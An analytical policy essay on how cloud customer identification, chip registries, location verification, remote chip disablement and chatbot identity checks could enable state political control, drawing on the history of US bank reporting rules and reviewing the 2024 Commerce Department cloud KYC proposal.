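# Compute monitoring, chip tracking and identity checks as instruments of state control

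## The instruments and how control could grow from them

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial-intelligence models. Since 2022, when the United States first restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, governments and companies have proposed or built several ways to monitor and ration it: identity checks on people who rent servers, records of where chips go, signals that show roughly where a chip is, and means of switching off chips or accounts. Identity checks on chatbot users have developed over the same period. The stated aims are national security, export control and the protection of children. A government could also use these tools to identify its critics and take away services they depend on. How easily it could do so varies considerably between instruments, and depends as much on the rules around each one as on the engineering.

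### Why compute is easier to watch than software

The model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers by running huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusting them slightly each time. For the largest models, this takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which requires thousands of specialised chips networked to work as one machine. Haydn Belfield, quoted by the University of Cambridge in 2024, described data centres the size of several football fields that draw dozens of megawatts.

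Anyone who has the file containing a trained AI model can copy it and send it abroad in an afternoon, which is impossible with the data centre that trained it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) turned this contrast into the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need space and power. Chips are also excludable, meaning a seller can supply one buyer and refuse another. Their use is quantifiable, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Very few firms make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Sastry and colleagues also found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled most of the data centres outside China that could train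 large models. A government that wants to monitor or stop large-scale AI work therefore needs the cooperation of perhaps a dozen companies.

Compute monitoring is much weaker for small models and everyday use. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, and chips and algorithms improve every year, so a given capability needs less hardware over time. A regulator who wants to keep monitoring that capability will feel pressure to lower the compute threshold and include smaller users.

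### The five instruments

Most organisations that need AI chips rent them through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which a provider supplies computing, storage and networking, and customers run software they choose. Customer identification, or know-your-customer (KYC), requires the provider to establish who the customer is. It should stop a buyer who cannot lawfully import a chip from renting the same chip in a third country. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the same purpose for its new rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) see merit in a broader bill that would require cloud companies to verify both buyers and end users.

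A chip registry records which AI chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Makers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, and auditors look for missing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an ambitious version in which every high-performance chip gets a cryptographic identifier at the factory and customs officers seize undeclared ones. Supporters want to find hidden clusters, and some want the means to enforce an international pause in AI development.

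Location verification checks that a chip is still roughly where its owner promised to keep it. In the ping-based version, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Neither can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Interest in these checks comes from chip smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require some form of location check, was being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

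Remote disablement makes a chip, an account or a model stop working from a distance. Providers can already close accounts and shut down hosted models, but chips would need new security features. Researchers at CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that secure mechanisms on the chip could limit what unauthorised users do with it, and so reduce the need for blunter export bans. Under one variant, offline licensing, a chip runs only while it has a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reserves this for high-risk scenarios and less trusted actors. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) objected that users at home and abroad would fear a unilateral shutdown by the US government.

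Identity checks apply at the other end of the chain, to the people who use models. Legislators mostly want them to keep children away from certain services, while companies also use them against fraud and abuse. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, changed its policy in mid-2026 so that it may ask some users for a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. The company told reporters that this applied to a small group of users with flagged accounts, as a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Alajaji and Jue (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, object in *Age Verification is a Privacy Nightmare* that laws aimed at young people expose everyone, because adults have to prove that they are adults.

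### What political control needs

To use these instruments against an opponent, an official must be able to identify people, observe what they do, deny them services, and choose targets without having to satisfy a published test. No single instrument provides all four abilities.

| Instrument | Identify a person | Observe what they do | Deny a service | Choose targets at discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
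| Cloud customer identification | Yes: name, payment and contact details | Partly: amount and type of computing | Yes, by refusing or closing an account | If officials can name barred customers without published criteria |
| Chip registry | Owners only, mostly companies | Holdings and transfers | Indirectly, by blocking a transfer or seizing chips | If officials control a blacklist |
| Location verification | No, unless joined to a registry | Rough position of a chip | No | Little, beyond whom to investigate |
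| Remote disablement | No | No | Yes | If whoever holds the switch needs no stated ground |
| Identity checks on model users | Yes: documents, sometimes a face | Yes, if the company links identity to conversations | Yes, by locking the account | If the grounds for flagging an account are vague or secret |

Critics and defenders often mean different things by "observation". Cloud companies already hold enough data to tell roughly what kind of work a customer does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, though nobody has tested them systematically against customers who try to disguise their work. Such data reveals much less than the customer's files would, and large providers let customers encrypt those files with their own keys.

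*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a study of the constitutional questions, bases its argument on this line between usage figures and content. It also shows how a rule can blur the line. A US rule proposed in January 2024 would require cloud providers to report foreign customers' training runs if the model could aid malicious cyber activity, but the proposal did not specify how to judge that. A provider might have to look at the customer's data to find out. A chatbot company has no such separation from content, because its model ordinarily has to process the user's words to answer them.

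Discretion is the only one of the four capacities that comes from law and administrative habit, so engineers can neither supply nor remove it. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on grounds it had not published, and the company switched them off for every customer. Neither step involved a new chip feature. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* treats the episode as a warning about power without a stated standard.

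### Three forms of mission creep

Mission creep is the spread of a power or dataset to purposes, people or agencies beyond those it was created for. These three forms call for different defences, so it helps drafters to distinguish them.

A measure acquires **new purposes** when officials use the same data or switch for a different end. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an essay against proposals to build monitoring and shut-off features into AI chips, Vipra gives the example of facial recognition that police adopt to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. Vipra expects the same of chips, because a government that can monitor and shut down dangerous computing could do the same to computing it merely finds inconvenient. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from IAPS, a think tank that favours location checks, already notes that regulators might later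 lock down or throttle chips found in restricted places.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill rules this out. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says it "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause the fund quotes only bars anyone from construing the act as requiring one. That would stop an agency from interpreting this act to require a kill switch, but a later Congress could still pass a law that does.

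**New people** can come under a measure without any change to its text. Sastry and colleagues concede that a KYC threshold which looks high today could cover a sizable part of the AI industry as everyone's compute use grows. A government can also widen a measure's scope quickly by issuing a new rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access also imposed licence requirements on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers. The government cited the risk of diversion, which may well be a good reason, but the rule took effect only three days after its public filing.

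**New agencies** gain access when the office that collected the data shares it, or when another office obtains the power to demand it. The instrument stays the same, and the people in the records may never learn of the new access. Banking is the natural place to look for evidence of this because its customer checks are much older.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of "politically motivated denial of computing access" and cites Vipra for the view that creep is likely rather than speculative. Vipra's essay offers a plausible mechanism and one analogy from policing, but this isn't enough to show that creep is likely, because the essay doesn't measure what share of such systems spread.

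Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, call it a "double-edged sword" that could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they ask how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse a chip registry. Their main answer is to limit the rules to high-end data-centre AI chips. They estimate that these made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so such rules would leave nearly all computing alone. This is a strong reply to fears about registries and location checks, but a much weaker one to fears about identity checks on chatbot users, because those checks would affect very large numbers of ordinary people.

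### How separate records combine

In a hypothetical case, an opposition group rents a few cloud servers for its website and membership list, which its treasurer pays for by card. A volunteer uses a chatbot to draft leaflets and word a permit application for a march. The cloud provider has the treasurer's name, phone number and card details, plus a log of the internet addresses used to manage the servers. The chatbot company once flagged the volunteer's account, so its verification contractor has a passport scan and a selfie. Neither company knows very much, since the cloud provider sees just a paying customer and the chatbot company sees just a user interested in marches.

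The interior ministry then obtains the cloud provider's records under a security law and the chatbot company's under a child protection law. The same internet address appears in both, so the ministry can now identify someone who works for the group by face and passport number. It also learns the date and route of the march from the chat log. An official asks the cloud provider to suspend the account pending a security review, which ends the day after the election. The chip registry helps a little by showing which other data centres in the country could host the group, so the ministry knows which to call first.

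Each request might be lawful on its own. The harm comes from combining the records, and several design choices would have prevented it. A KYC rule confined to training runs of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered the group, since Sastry and colleagues put the price of renting that much compute at $100 million or more in 2024. The chatbot company would have held no passport if it had accepted a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement such as "over 18" without revealing anything else. Even then, *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) points out that somebody earlier in the chain still has to check a document and that the resulting store of documents attracts hackers; it would also attract the ministry.

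### Questions to ask of any measure

The scenario suggests what to look for in a bill, a regulation or a company policy:

- **What is collected?** A name, a usage figure and the text of a conversation carry very different risks. Vague duties, such as reporting "dangerous" models, tend to pull in more than the drafter listed.
- **From whom?** A threshold in operations or chips limits this only while it stays above ordinary use, so the date of its next review matters as well as the number.
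- **Who holds it?** The choice is not only between the company and the state. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 study from Georgetown University, recommends that a certified third party run the servers for location checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.
- **Who may read it?** This includes agencies that can demand the data under some other law, contractors, and foreign governments with power over the company.
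- **Who can cut access?** A measure that only collects information may still sit beside an existing power to suspend accounts or revoke licences.
- **Who can object?** The person cut off needs to know that it happened, on what ground, and which court or office can reverse it in time to matter; a group that gets its servers back after the election has won very little.

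## What happened to customer identification in banking

US banks have had to record their customers' identities for the government since 1972. Proposals for cloud KYC take their name and most of their method from those rules. One country's history is not enough to estimate odds, but it includes dates and numbers, which the comparison with facial recognition lacked.

### From keeping records to reporting customers

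Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to reduce bank secrecy, because it worried about tax evaders with Swiss accounts and about large American banks that had stopped photographing the cheques they handled. Title I of the act made banks keep records of who their customers were and copies of many cheques. Those records stayed in the bank, and Congress intended investigators to get them only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. Title II was more intrusive because it made banks send reports to the government without waiting for a request. A 1972 regulation required these reports, now called currency transaction reports, for cash transactions above $10,000.

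Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that making a bank keep records was not a search, since the government still needed legal process to see them. The ACLU feared that bank records would expose its members and donors, but the Court called that claim premature because no official had asked for the records. The depositors could not challenge the cash reports because none of them had alleged a transaction above $10,000, so the Court did not decide whether a bank must tell a customer about a report. Anyone who challenges a cloud rule before officials misuse it also risks having the claim rejected as premature.

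Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, voted with the six-justice majority but wrote that "financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs", and warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions for him. Yet two years later Powell wrote the opinion in *United States v. Miller*, where the U.S. Supreme Court found that depositors had no protected Fourth Amendment interest in their bank's records.

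Congress and the Treasury then extended the system several times. In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious activity reports, which a bank must file when it suspects a crime and must keep secret from the customer. After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act required banks to verify customers' identities as well as record them. The resulting rules require banks to collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. Casinos, money transmitters, securities brokers and dealers in precious metals also acquired reporting duties. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the system, now receives reports from about 335,000 registered institutions and other filers, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

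### How inflation lowered the threshold

The $10,000 threshold has never changed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. Prices have risen by roughly another 10 percent since, so the original threshold would now be about $80,000. The 10 percent estimate is based on a figure in an investment newsletter, *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule* (Gayed, 2026), that $3,000 today is worth $1,359 in 1995 dollars. According to America's Credit Unions (2024), a trade group that wants fewer reports, $10,000 fell from close to a typical family's yearly income in 1972 to 13 percent of it in 2022.

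Powell had warned about an extension of the regulations, and inflation extended them because the reporting threshold was not updated. Banks and other businesses filed 12.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2002 and 21.5 million in 2025. GAO found that indexing the threshold to inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year from 2014 to 2023.

Officials have known about the problem for decades. GAO's *Money Laundering* concluded in 1994 that the number of reports could fall substantially without harming law enforcement, but in 2008 GAO favoured keeping the threshold (American Banker, *Government Study Hurts Case for CTR Relief*). A law that took effect in January 2021 ordered the Treasury to review the threshold within a year. By July 2024 the Treasury had still not reported, apparently without consequence. FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026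 that officials might raise the threshold, though they had left the change out of a related rule proposal (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). By September the Treasury secretary was still only considering an increase (PYMNTS, 2026, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*).

The government has also lowered the threshold on purpose. In March 2025 it required money transmitters and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $200 or more. About 1.3 million people lived there, according to American Banker's *FinCEN tightens rules for transactions near the southern border*. FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 six months later, but it has kept renewing the temporary order. The current version covers parts of eight counties and runs to March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic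 targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

Some expansions fail, as when FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a six-year-old plan in November 2026 to lower the threshold for collecting details on certain cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). The spread in banking has been slow and partly reversible, but the largest part of it required no decision.

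### Who reads the reports, and what they are worth

Under the regulations of the early 1970s, another federal department that wanted a report had to ask in writing, and its head had to state what information it wanted, for which investigation, and why. Today 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the database directly. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal year 2025, nearly all of them by federal agencies that have integrated the data into their own systems. GAO found that nine agencies had agreements to download the data as of 2023. FinCEN doesn't track what these agencies do with their copies, although each must keep its own access logs.

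Police and other agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This is a rough measure of use, because an investigator can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read the main details on a results page without opening a report. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of agencies with direct access called the reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. But about 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said they could have done so with similar efficiency.

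The tax authority's criminal investigators are among the system's strongest defenders. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6 percent of the cases they opened had at least one bank report linked to the main subject. Only 11.7 percent of cases began with a report, according to FinCEN, and just 9.2 percent of those began with a cash report, or roughly one case in a hundred overall. Defenders reply, with good reason, that criminals who know about the threshold split their deposits to avoid it, and the splitting gives them away. Counting opened reports misses this effect. Three-quarters of the agencies surveyed thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime.

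Some banks also dispute FinCEN's cost estimates, which imply about $3.40 per cash report, or $73 million a year at the current volume. They told GAO that the true figure was between $10 and $81 per report, which would put the annual total between $215 million and $1.7 billion. The $1.7 billion figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every filer spends as much per report as the most expensive bank interviewed.

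### Why banks report too much and drop customers

A bank may exempt some routine business customers from cash reports, but large banks told GAO that they rarely do because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing. One large bank records who is making any cash transaction of $500 or more, in case several add up to $10,000 in a day. The standard form also has optional boxes. Filers complete the one for gender 77 percent of the time, although most agencies rarely or never use that information.

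Banks' incentives explain this. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, all for doing too little. A bank that files a needless report pays only the cost of filing it, and federal law protects the bank from a lawsuit by the customer. The customer has little room to object. Someone who makes two smaller deposits to avoid giving personal details may be committing a crime called structuring, which the bank must report as suspicious.

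Closing an account is often the safest choice for the bank. In a 2018 study of banks near the Mexican border, GAO estimated that about 80 percent had closed accounts over money-laundering risk in the previous few years. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, but others ran cash businesses that cost the bank more to check than they brought in.

### Political uses

In February 2022 the Canadian government invoked the Emergencies Act against protesters who were using trucks to block central Ottawa and several border crossings in opposition to Covid-19 rules. An emergency order told banks to stop serving people involved in the banned assemblies. Banks needed no court order to do this, and the order protected them from lawsuits if they acted in good faith. Police gave names to the banks, which froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The banks could do this within days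 because they already knew who owned each account.

The government said that the freezes helped end the blockades without violence, and it revoked the emergency after nine days. A public inquiry concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency. In January 2024, the Federal Court held instead that the declaration was unreasonable and that the freezes had breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026, nearly four years after the account holders regained access to their money. The government made the order's anti-money-laundering duties for crowdfunding platforms permanent in April 2022.

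The American dispute over "debanking" is about accounts that banks chose to close themselves. An executive order of August 2025 accused banks of dropping customers for their political or religious beliefs, and told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a concern. The banks deny closing accounts over politics and blame money-laundering rules and the supervisors who enforce them. In December 2025 a federal bank regulator published preliminary findings that the nine largest banks had restricted whole industries, such as oil and firearms. The findings are decent evidence that banks restricted industries, but little evidence that they dropped individual customers for their opinions. Individual cases are hard to settle, because a bank that closes an account after filing a suspicious activity report is not allowed to reveal that the report exists.

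Nine months later the same administration turned customer checks towards immigration. The White House presented its executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026) as protection against illicit finance. The order's stated targets include the risks of lending to people whom the government could deport, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Pressures Lenders to Account for Citizenship Status* (2026). It tells regulators to examine rules that could reveal customers' citizenship status, as Cooley's *White House Issues Executive Orders Targeting Financial System Integrity, Fintech Innovation* notes, but it does not make banks check every customer's citizenship. In November, FinCEN then proposed a rule on companies' owners. Banks could ask for more information about them, but would no longer have to repeat the check for each new account, according to Newsroom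 America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Immigration is a new purpose for a system that Congress built to find tax evaders and organised crime, though a supporter can reasonably say that lenders need to know whether a borrower may have to leave the country.

Governments elsewhere have used international standards as a pretext for restricting civic groups. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing and assesses how well countries follow them. Governments take these assessments seriously because a poor one can deter foreign banks. Under FATF's Recommendation 8, governments should protect non-profit organisations from terrorist financiers. Turkey cited FATF standards for a law of December 2020 that let the interior minister suspend association officials facing terrorism charges. The Venice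 Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, found that the law went further than those standards required. Ugandan authorities froze the accounts of two networks of civic groups shortly before the January 2021 election, citing suspected terrorist financing, which the groups denied.

The FATF acknowledged in 2021 that some governments had misapplied its standards against non-profits, and in 2023 it revised Recommendation 8 to require focused and proportionate measures. This shows that a security standard can give a government a respectable reason for something it may have wanted to do anyway, though it does not show how often such abuse happens.

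### How far the comparison with cloud and AI services holds

The comparison between banks and cloud companies is strongest on incentives. A cloud company that faces fines for missing a suspicious customer but no penalty for reporting an innocent one would have the same reasons as a bank to file too many reports, collect customer details even below the threshold, and drop awkward customers.

The comparison with banking is weaker for a rule that only makes companies identify customers and keep the records. In banking, most of the spread described above came through Title II, which put reports into a government database that other agencies could search. Title I records are more like a cloud company's own customer files, which the government can still get but has to request. A drafter who wants identity checks without the rest of the system used in banking should therefore look most closely at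 any duty to report, even one that starts small.

AI services can hold more revealing records than banks do. Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Shultz*, argued that cheques reveal a person's doctors, political allies and religion. He imagined the same logic leading the government to collect similar reports from bookshops and record every telephone call. A chatbot's logs are closer to those recorded calls than to cheques, because they can contain a user's questions, drafts and doubts. A bank-style reporting duty would therefore do more harm if applied to AI services, even if it were never extended further.

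A customer rejected by one bank can try thousands of others, but a group that needs a large cluster of AI chips has very few providers to choose from. An identification duty limited to those who rent such clusters would at first cover far fewer people than the banking rules, though, because almost every adult needs a bank account. If the duty applied above a fixed amount of computing power, it might soon cover many more, since computing power gets cheaper much faster than money loses value. Inflation took half a century to cut the cash threshold to an eighth of its value.

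### Warning signs

A fixed threshold is suspect if the text that sets it doesn't provide for automatic adjustment. Congress has a model in an amendment text from the House Financial Services Committee (2026), which would raise certain $1,000 reporting thresholds to $3,000 and adjust them for consumer prices every five years. The equivalent for compute would be to adjust the threshold according to how much ordinary customers use, with a default that applies if the agency misses its deadline.

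The ban on telling customers that their bank has reported them is harder to judge. Telling a suspect about a live investigation can ruin it, so a temporary ban is easy to defend. But the banking ban has no expiry date, and a customer may never learn why an account was closed. A draft compute rule that copies the ban without adding a time limit, or without letting an outside body see the reports, would remove the main way anyone would discover that they were being used politically.

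If a draft law fines compute providers for missed reports and protects them from lawsuits over mistaken ones, they will over-report regardless of what the guidance asks. If the agency has to publish how many reports it receives and how many anyone opens, the over-reporting should show up early in those figures. In banking, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had to work out for itself how many reports were opened, more than fifty years after the reports began.

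## Reviewing a rule that makes cloud providers identify customers

The most detailed American attempt to bring bank-style identity checks to cloud computing is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 and appears never to have finished. The rule stems from two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. It required the department to make providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) verify the identities of their foreign customers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a broader order on AI, added a duty to report foreigners who rent computing power to train certain large models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both duties in one draft. Customer records meant to help stop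 hackers thus gained a second purpose, tracking AI training, before any provider had to keep them.

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which called for the reporting duty, but kept his own earlier order, which called for the identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, listed the proposal as not yet enacted in March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. None of these events prevents the department from reviving the proposal.

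### What the draft asks of customers

The draft rule applies to any US person who offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including resellers, but not to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It defines IaaS to include free trials, cheap virtual servers, content delivery networks and proxy services, so it covers much more than clusters of AI chips. People in censored countries use proxies to reach blocked sites, and small news outlets use content delivery networks to stay online when someone floods their servers with traffic. The rule could require both groups to identify themselves to an American company.

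Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider must collect the customer's name, street address, email address and phone number. It must also record where the customer will use the service from and how they will pay, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. The bureau left out national identity numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome. Once the account is running, the provider logs each IP address from which someone uses or administers it, with the date and time. The provider must also verify the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. If the customer is an organisation, the provider must do the same for its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or has "substantial control" over it.

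The rule affects Americans too, because a provider can't identify foreign customers without asking everyone. A US person is exempt from the rest of the rule only if the provider has used "reasonable due diligence" to check the claim and every beneficial owner is also a US person. A charity registered in New York but run by an exile in Tbilisi would therefore face the full set of checks. The bureau's explanation of the draft goes further than the rule text by having providers collect the basic data from all prospective customers. Drafters should remove such discrepancies, because a cautious company will follow the broader version.

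Providers must keep foreign customers' records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. So if a foreign newspaper rented a server for ten years, the provider would hold the record of its first login for at least twelve years.

The reporting duty applies when a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The provider has 15 days to send the department the customer's identifying details, payment data and IP logs. The report must also give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end of the training run, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. The department can then ask for any other information that bears on national security. A provider can't avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate, since "knowledge"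 includes being aware of a high probability that a transaction is covered.

| Customer | What the provider does | What it must keep | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US person, with only US beneficial owners | Checks the claim to be a US person | Nothing specified | Nothing about the individual customer |
| Foreign person | Collects the listed data and verifies identity | All of it, until two years after closure or last use | Records on legal request; yearly statistics on the provider's customers |
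| Foreign person who may train a covered model | The same, plus a report within 15 days | The same | Identity, payment data, IP logs and details of the run, without asking |

The draft would also let the Secretary of Commerce bar a foreign person, or everyone in a foreign country, from opening or keeping accounts. The secretary must publish an unclassified explanation and notify two congressional committees within 10 days, and providers get at least 180 days before they have to act. A ban lapses after a year unless the secretary publishes an extension. These safeguards are much better than those in June 2026, when the government restricted two Anthropic models without publishing its grounds. But the draft gives barred customers no procedure for answering the accusation, and a country-wide ban would cut off dissidents as well as hackers.

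### Objections from civil-liberties groups

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group in Washington, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but argued that the reporting duty would force companies to break the law. The Stored Communications Act bars companies that store or process data for the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception such as an emergency applies. Many cloud companies fit that description, and the details they would have to report are largely the ones the act protects. The group added that the emergency-powers statute behind the draft rule could not override the act, because a general grant of power does not override a specific prohibition. Robert Litt, formerly the top lawyer in the office that oversees US intelligence, and Richard Salgado, who once handled law-enforcement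 requests at Google, had made the same argument in *Lawfare* six days earlier.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) pointed out that the draft rule did not explain how it could be reconciled with the Stored Communications Act (SCA). The objection looks sound against an agency rule, but Congress could resolve the conflict by writing an exception into the SCA.

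The phrase "could be used" drew a separate complaint from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which could not tell which large models it would exclude. Ordinary coding models can help someone find security flaws, and the draft's examples of malicious activity include disinformation and social engineering, which any model that writes fluent text can assist. The complaint is right about the wording but may overstate its effect, because the draft left the exact technical conditions to later "interpretive rules" and Biden's order had set a very high interim figure of 10²⁶ operations. But agencies can usually issue interpretive rules without inviting comments, so a later official could have lowered the figure with little more than a notice in the Federal Register.

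The group also expected companies to end up demanding passports from Americans, because foreign visitors can hold American driving licences, so a licence does not prove that someone is a citizen or permanent resident. Companies that have to satisfy auditors then tend to keep copies of the documents they check. The group thought journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad had most to fear from these copies. It overlooked that the draft also counts anyone located in the United States as a US person. Most Americans at home could therefore probably have passed by showing where they were, though an American reporter on assignment in Istanbul would have needed a passport.

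The penalties give companies a further reason to keep too much customer information. A violation could bring a fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful one could bring up to 20 years in prison. As in banking, a company would face no penalty for wrongly turning a customer away, although the draft asks providers to plan some form of redress for people who fail the check.

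The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, human-rights groups and others, objected to keeping the records at all. It argued that "troves of customer data" attract government orders as well as hackers, and that civil-society groups around the world could suffer. The bureau believed that many providers already collect most of this information, and companies had told it in 2021 that they normally ask for an email address and a payment method. The draft would require many of them to also collect a verified identity, a login history and the names of the people behind an organisation. These additions matter far more to a group that works under a pseudonym than to a shoe retailer.

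The draft's limits on sharing would not protect such a group for long, because they permit any "lawful" access and one stated purpose of the rule is "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records".

### Cost and evasion

Industry raised doubts before the bureau drafted the rule. The bureau first asked for views in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Commenters generally favoured some kind of identity check, but some predicted that skilled hackers would get round it. Others expected the threat of country-wide bans to drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers.

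The bureau estimated the annualised cost of its proposal at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, a range too wide to be useful. Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many companies sell rented computing. The low estimate is based on 25 companies and the high one on 1,837, which includes every telecommunications reseller in the country. The low estimate is also based on 20-minute checks, approximately, and only 100 new accounts per provider that need checking each year, a number that is very hard to believe for the largest cloud companies. Neither estimate lists the cost of checking Americans separately.

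The cost would be hardest on small providers. The bureau estimates that designing the programme would take 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440, whether a firm has fifty customers or five million. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the trade group's members, who include web hosts and data centres, as small or medium-sized. The bureau let resellers use their supplier's programme but refused to exempt small firms, because attackers could then switch to those firms. If the rule drove some small firms out of business, their customers would depend more on the four companies that, by the bureau's account, dominate the market, and a government that wanted to cut someone off would have fewer companies to persuade.

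Providers of any size could avoid the identity checks, though not the AI reports, by running an anti-abuse programme approved by the department. When reviewing a programme, the department would consider whether the provider voluntarily cooperates with law enforcement, including by supplying forensic information. It could revoke the exemption at any time, so a provider that wanted to keep it would have little real choice about cooperating. A drafter worried about political misuse should strike the clause on cooperation, since it rewards companies for giving the police more than the law requires.

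### The case for checking customers

Foreign attackers rent an American server, use it and switch to another before investigators can identify them. If they rented it through a foreign reseller that recorded no names, a subpoena may produce nothing useful. Identity checks would probably not stop an intelligence service with good false papers, but they would hinder less capable criminals and leave investigators with a payment trail. The size of this effect is unknown, because the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the data to put a value on the benefits or to say with certainty how many attacks used rented servers.

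The other argument for customer checks is that they could also catch companies renting chips that export controls bar them from buying. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim based a narrow proposal on this argument in their 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would check only customers who rent enough compute to develop the most advanced models, and the government would adjust the threshold as technology changes. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers.

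Such a scheme would not cover the treasurer of a small opposition party, but the 2024 draft would if the party were foreign. Egan and Heim counted a provider's ability to suspend access at any moment as an advantage over limits on chip sales. It is an advantage when the customer is a foreign weapons programme, but it would be just as useful to a government in dispute with a domestic AI company.

### Identification through chip licences

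While the general rule stalled, the US government added customer identification to its terms for some export licences. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell certain AI chips to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the US measure of chip power) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to supply information about the buyer's own customers.

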